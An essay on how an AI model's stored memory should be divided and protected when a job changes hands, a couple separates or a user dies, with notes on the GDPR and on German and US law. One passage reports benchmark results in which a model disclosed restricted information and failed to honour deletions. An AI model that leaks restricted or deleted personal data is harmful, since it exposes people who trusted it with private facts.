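In a job handover, the assistant's memory is valuable and much of it belongs to the employer, so erasing everything would be wrong. Before Alice leaves, the assistant could list what it has learned and sort it into work records, her own preferences and private facts. The employer decides what happens to the work records, and Alice decides what happens to her preferences. The assistant should delete the private facts even if the employer wants to keep them. It can often name Alice to her successor, Bob, because he may need to call her about her work. If he asks why a customer pays less, the assistant should tell him that Alice agreed to the discount in March, but he doesn't need to know why she was away in April.

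Alice and Bob, a separating couple, have shared a household assistant for years and now live apart. Each is a former user to the other, and some memories, such as the children's school timetable, belong to both. Each should get a copy of the joint records and sole control of their own. The assistant should immediately stop combining Alice's information with Bob's, because it now has to keep each person's secrets from someone who knows what to ask. In *GateMem*'s household histories, GPT-5.4 mishandled 16.8% of requests for restricted information when it could read everything, and it failed on 11.4% of questions about facts it had been asked to delete.

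The greater danger is the account itself. If Bob set it up, he may be able to read Alice's requests or see when she opens her door. Even Liu's audience rule lets the owner see every record, which is reasonable for a personal assistant but gives one partner power over the other in a shared home. Alice should be able to take her data and leave without Bob's permission, and without a message telling him where she has gone.

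The GDPR doesn't protect the data of users who have died, though member states can. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave directions about their data. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that the parents of a girl who had died could have access to her Facebook account, because letters and diaries also pass to heirs. Most US states have adopted a model law under which executors can't read the content of someone's messages unless that person agreed. None of these rules was written for an assistant that people can question about what it remembers.

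If Alice left instructions, the provider should follow them within the law. If she left none, Bob, as her executor, needs to know which bills are due and where the insurance policy is, but not what she told the assistant about her marriage. The provider could answer his specific requests from the records without opening the whole memory to him. Her standing payments should stop until he confirms them. Carol is still alive, so the note about her surgery remains protected, and Bob has no more right to it than he had before Alice died.
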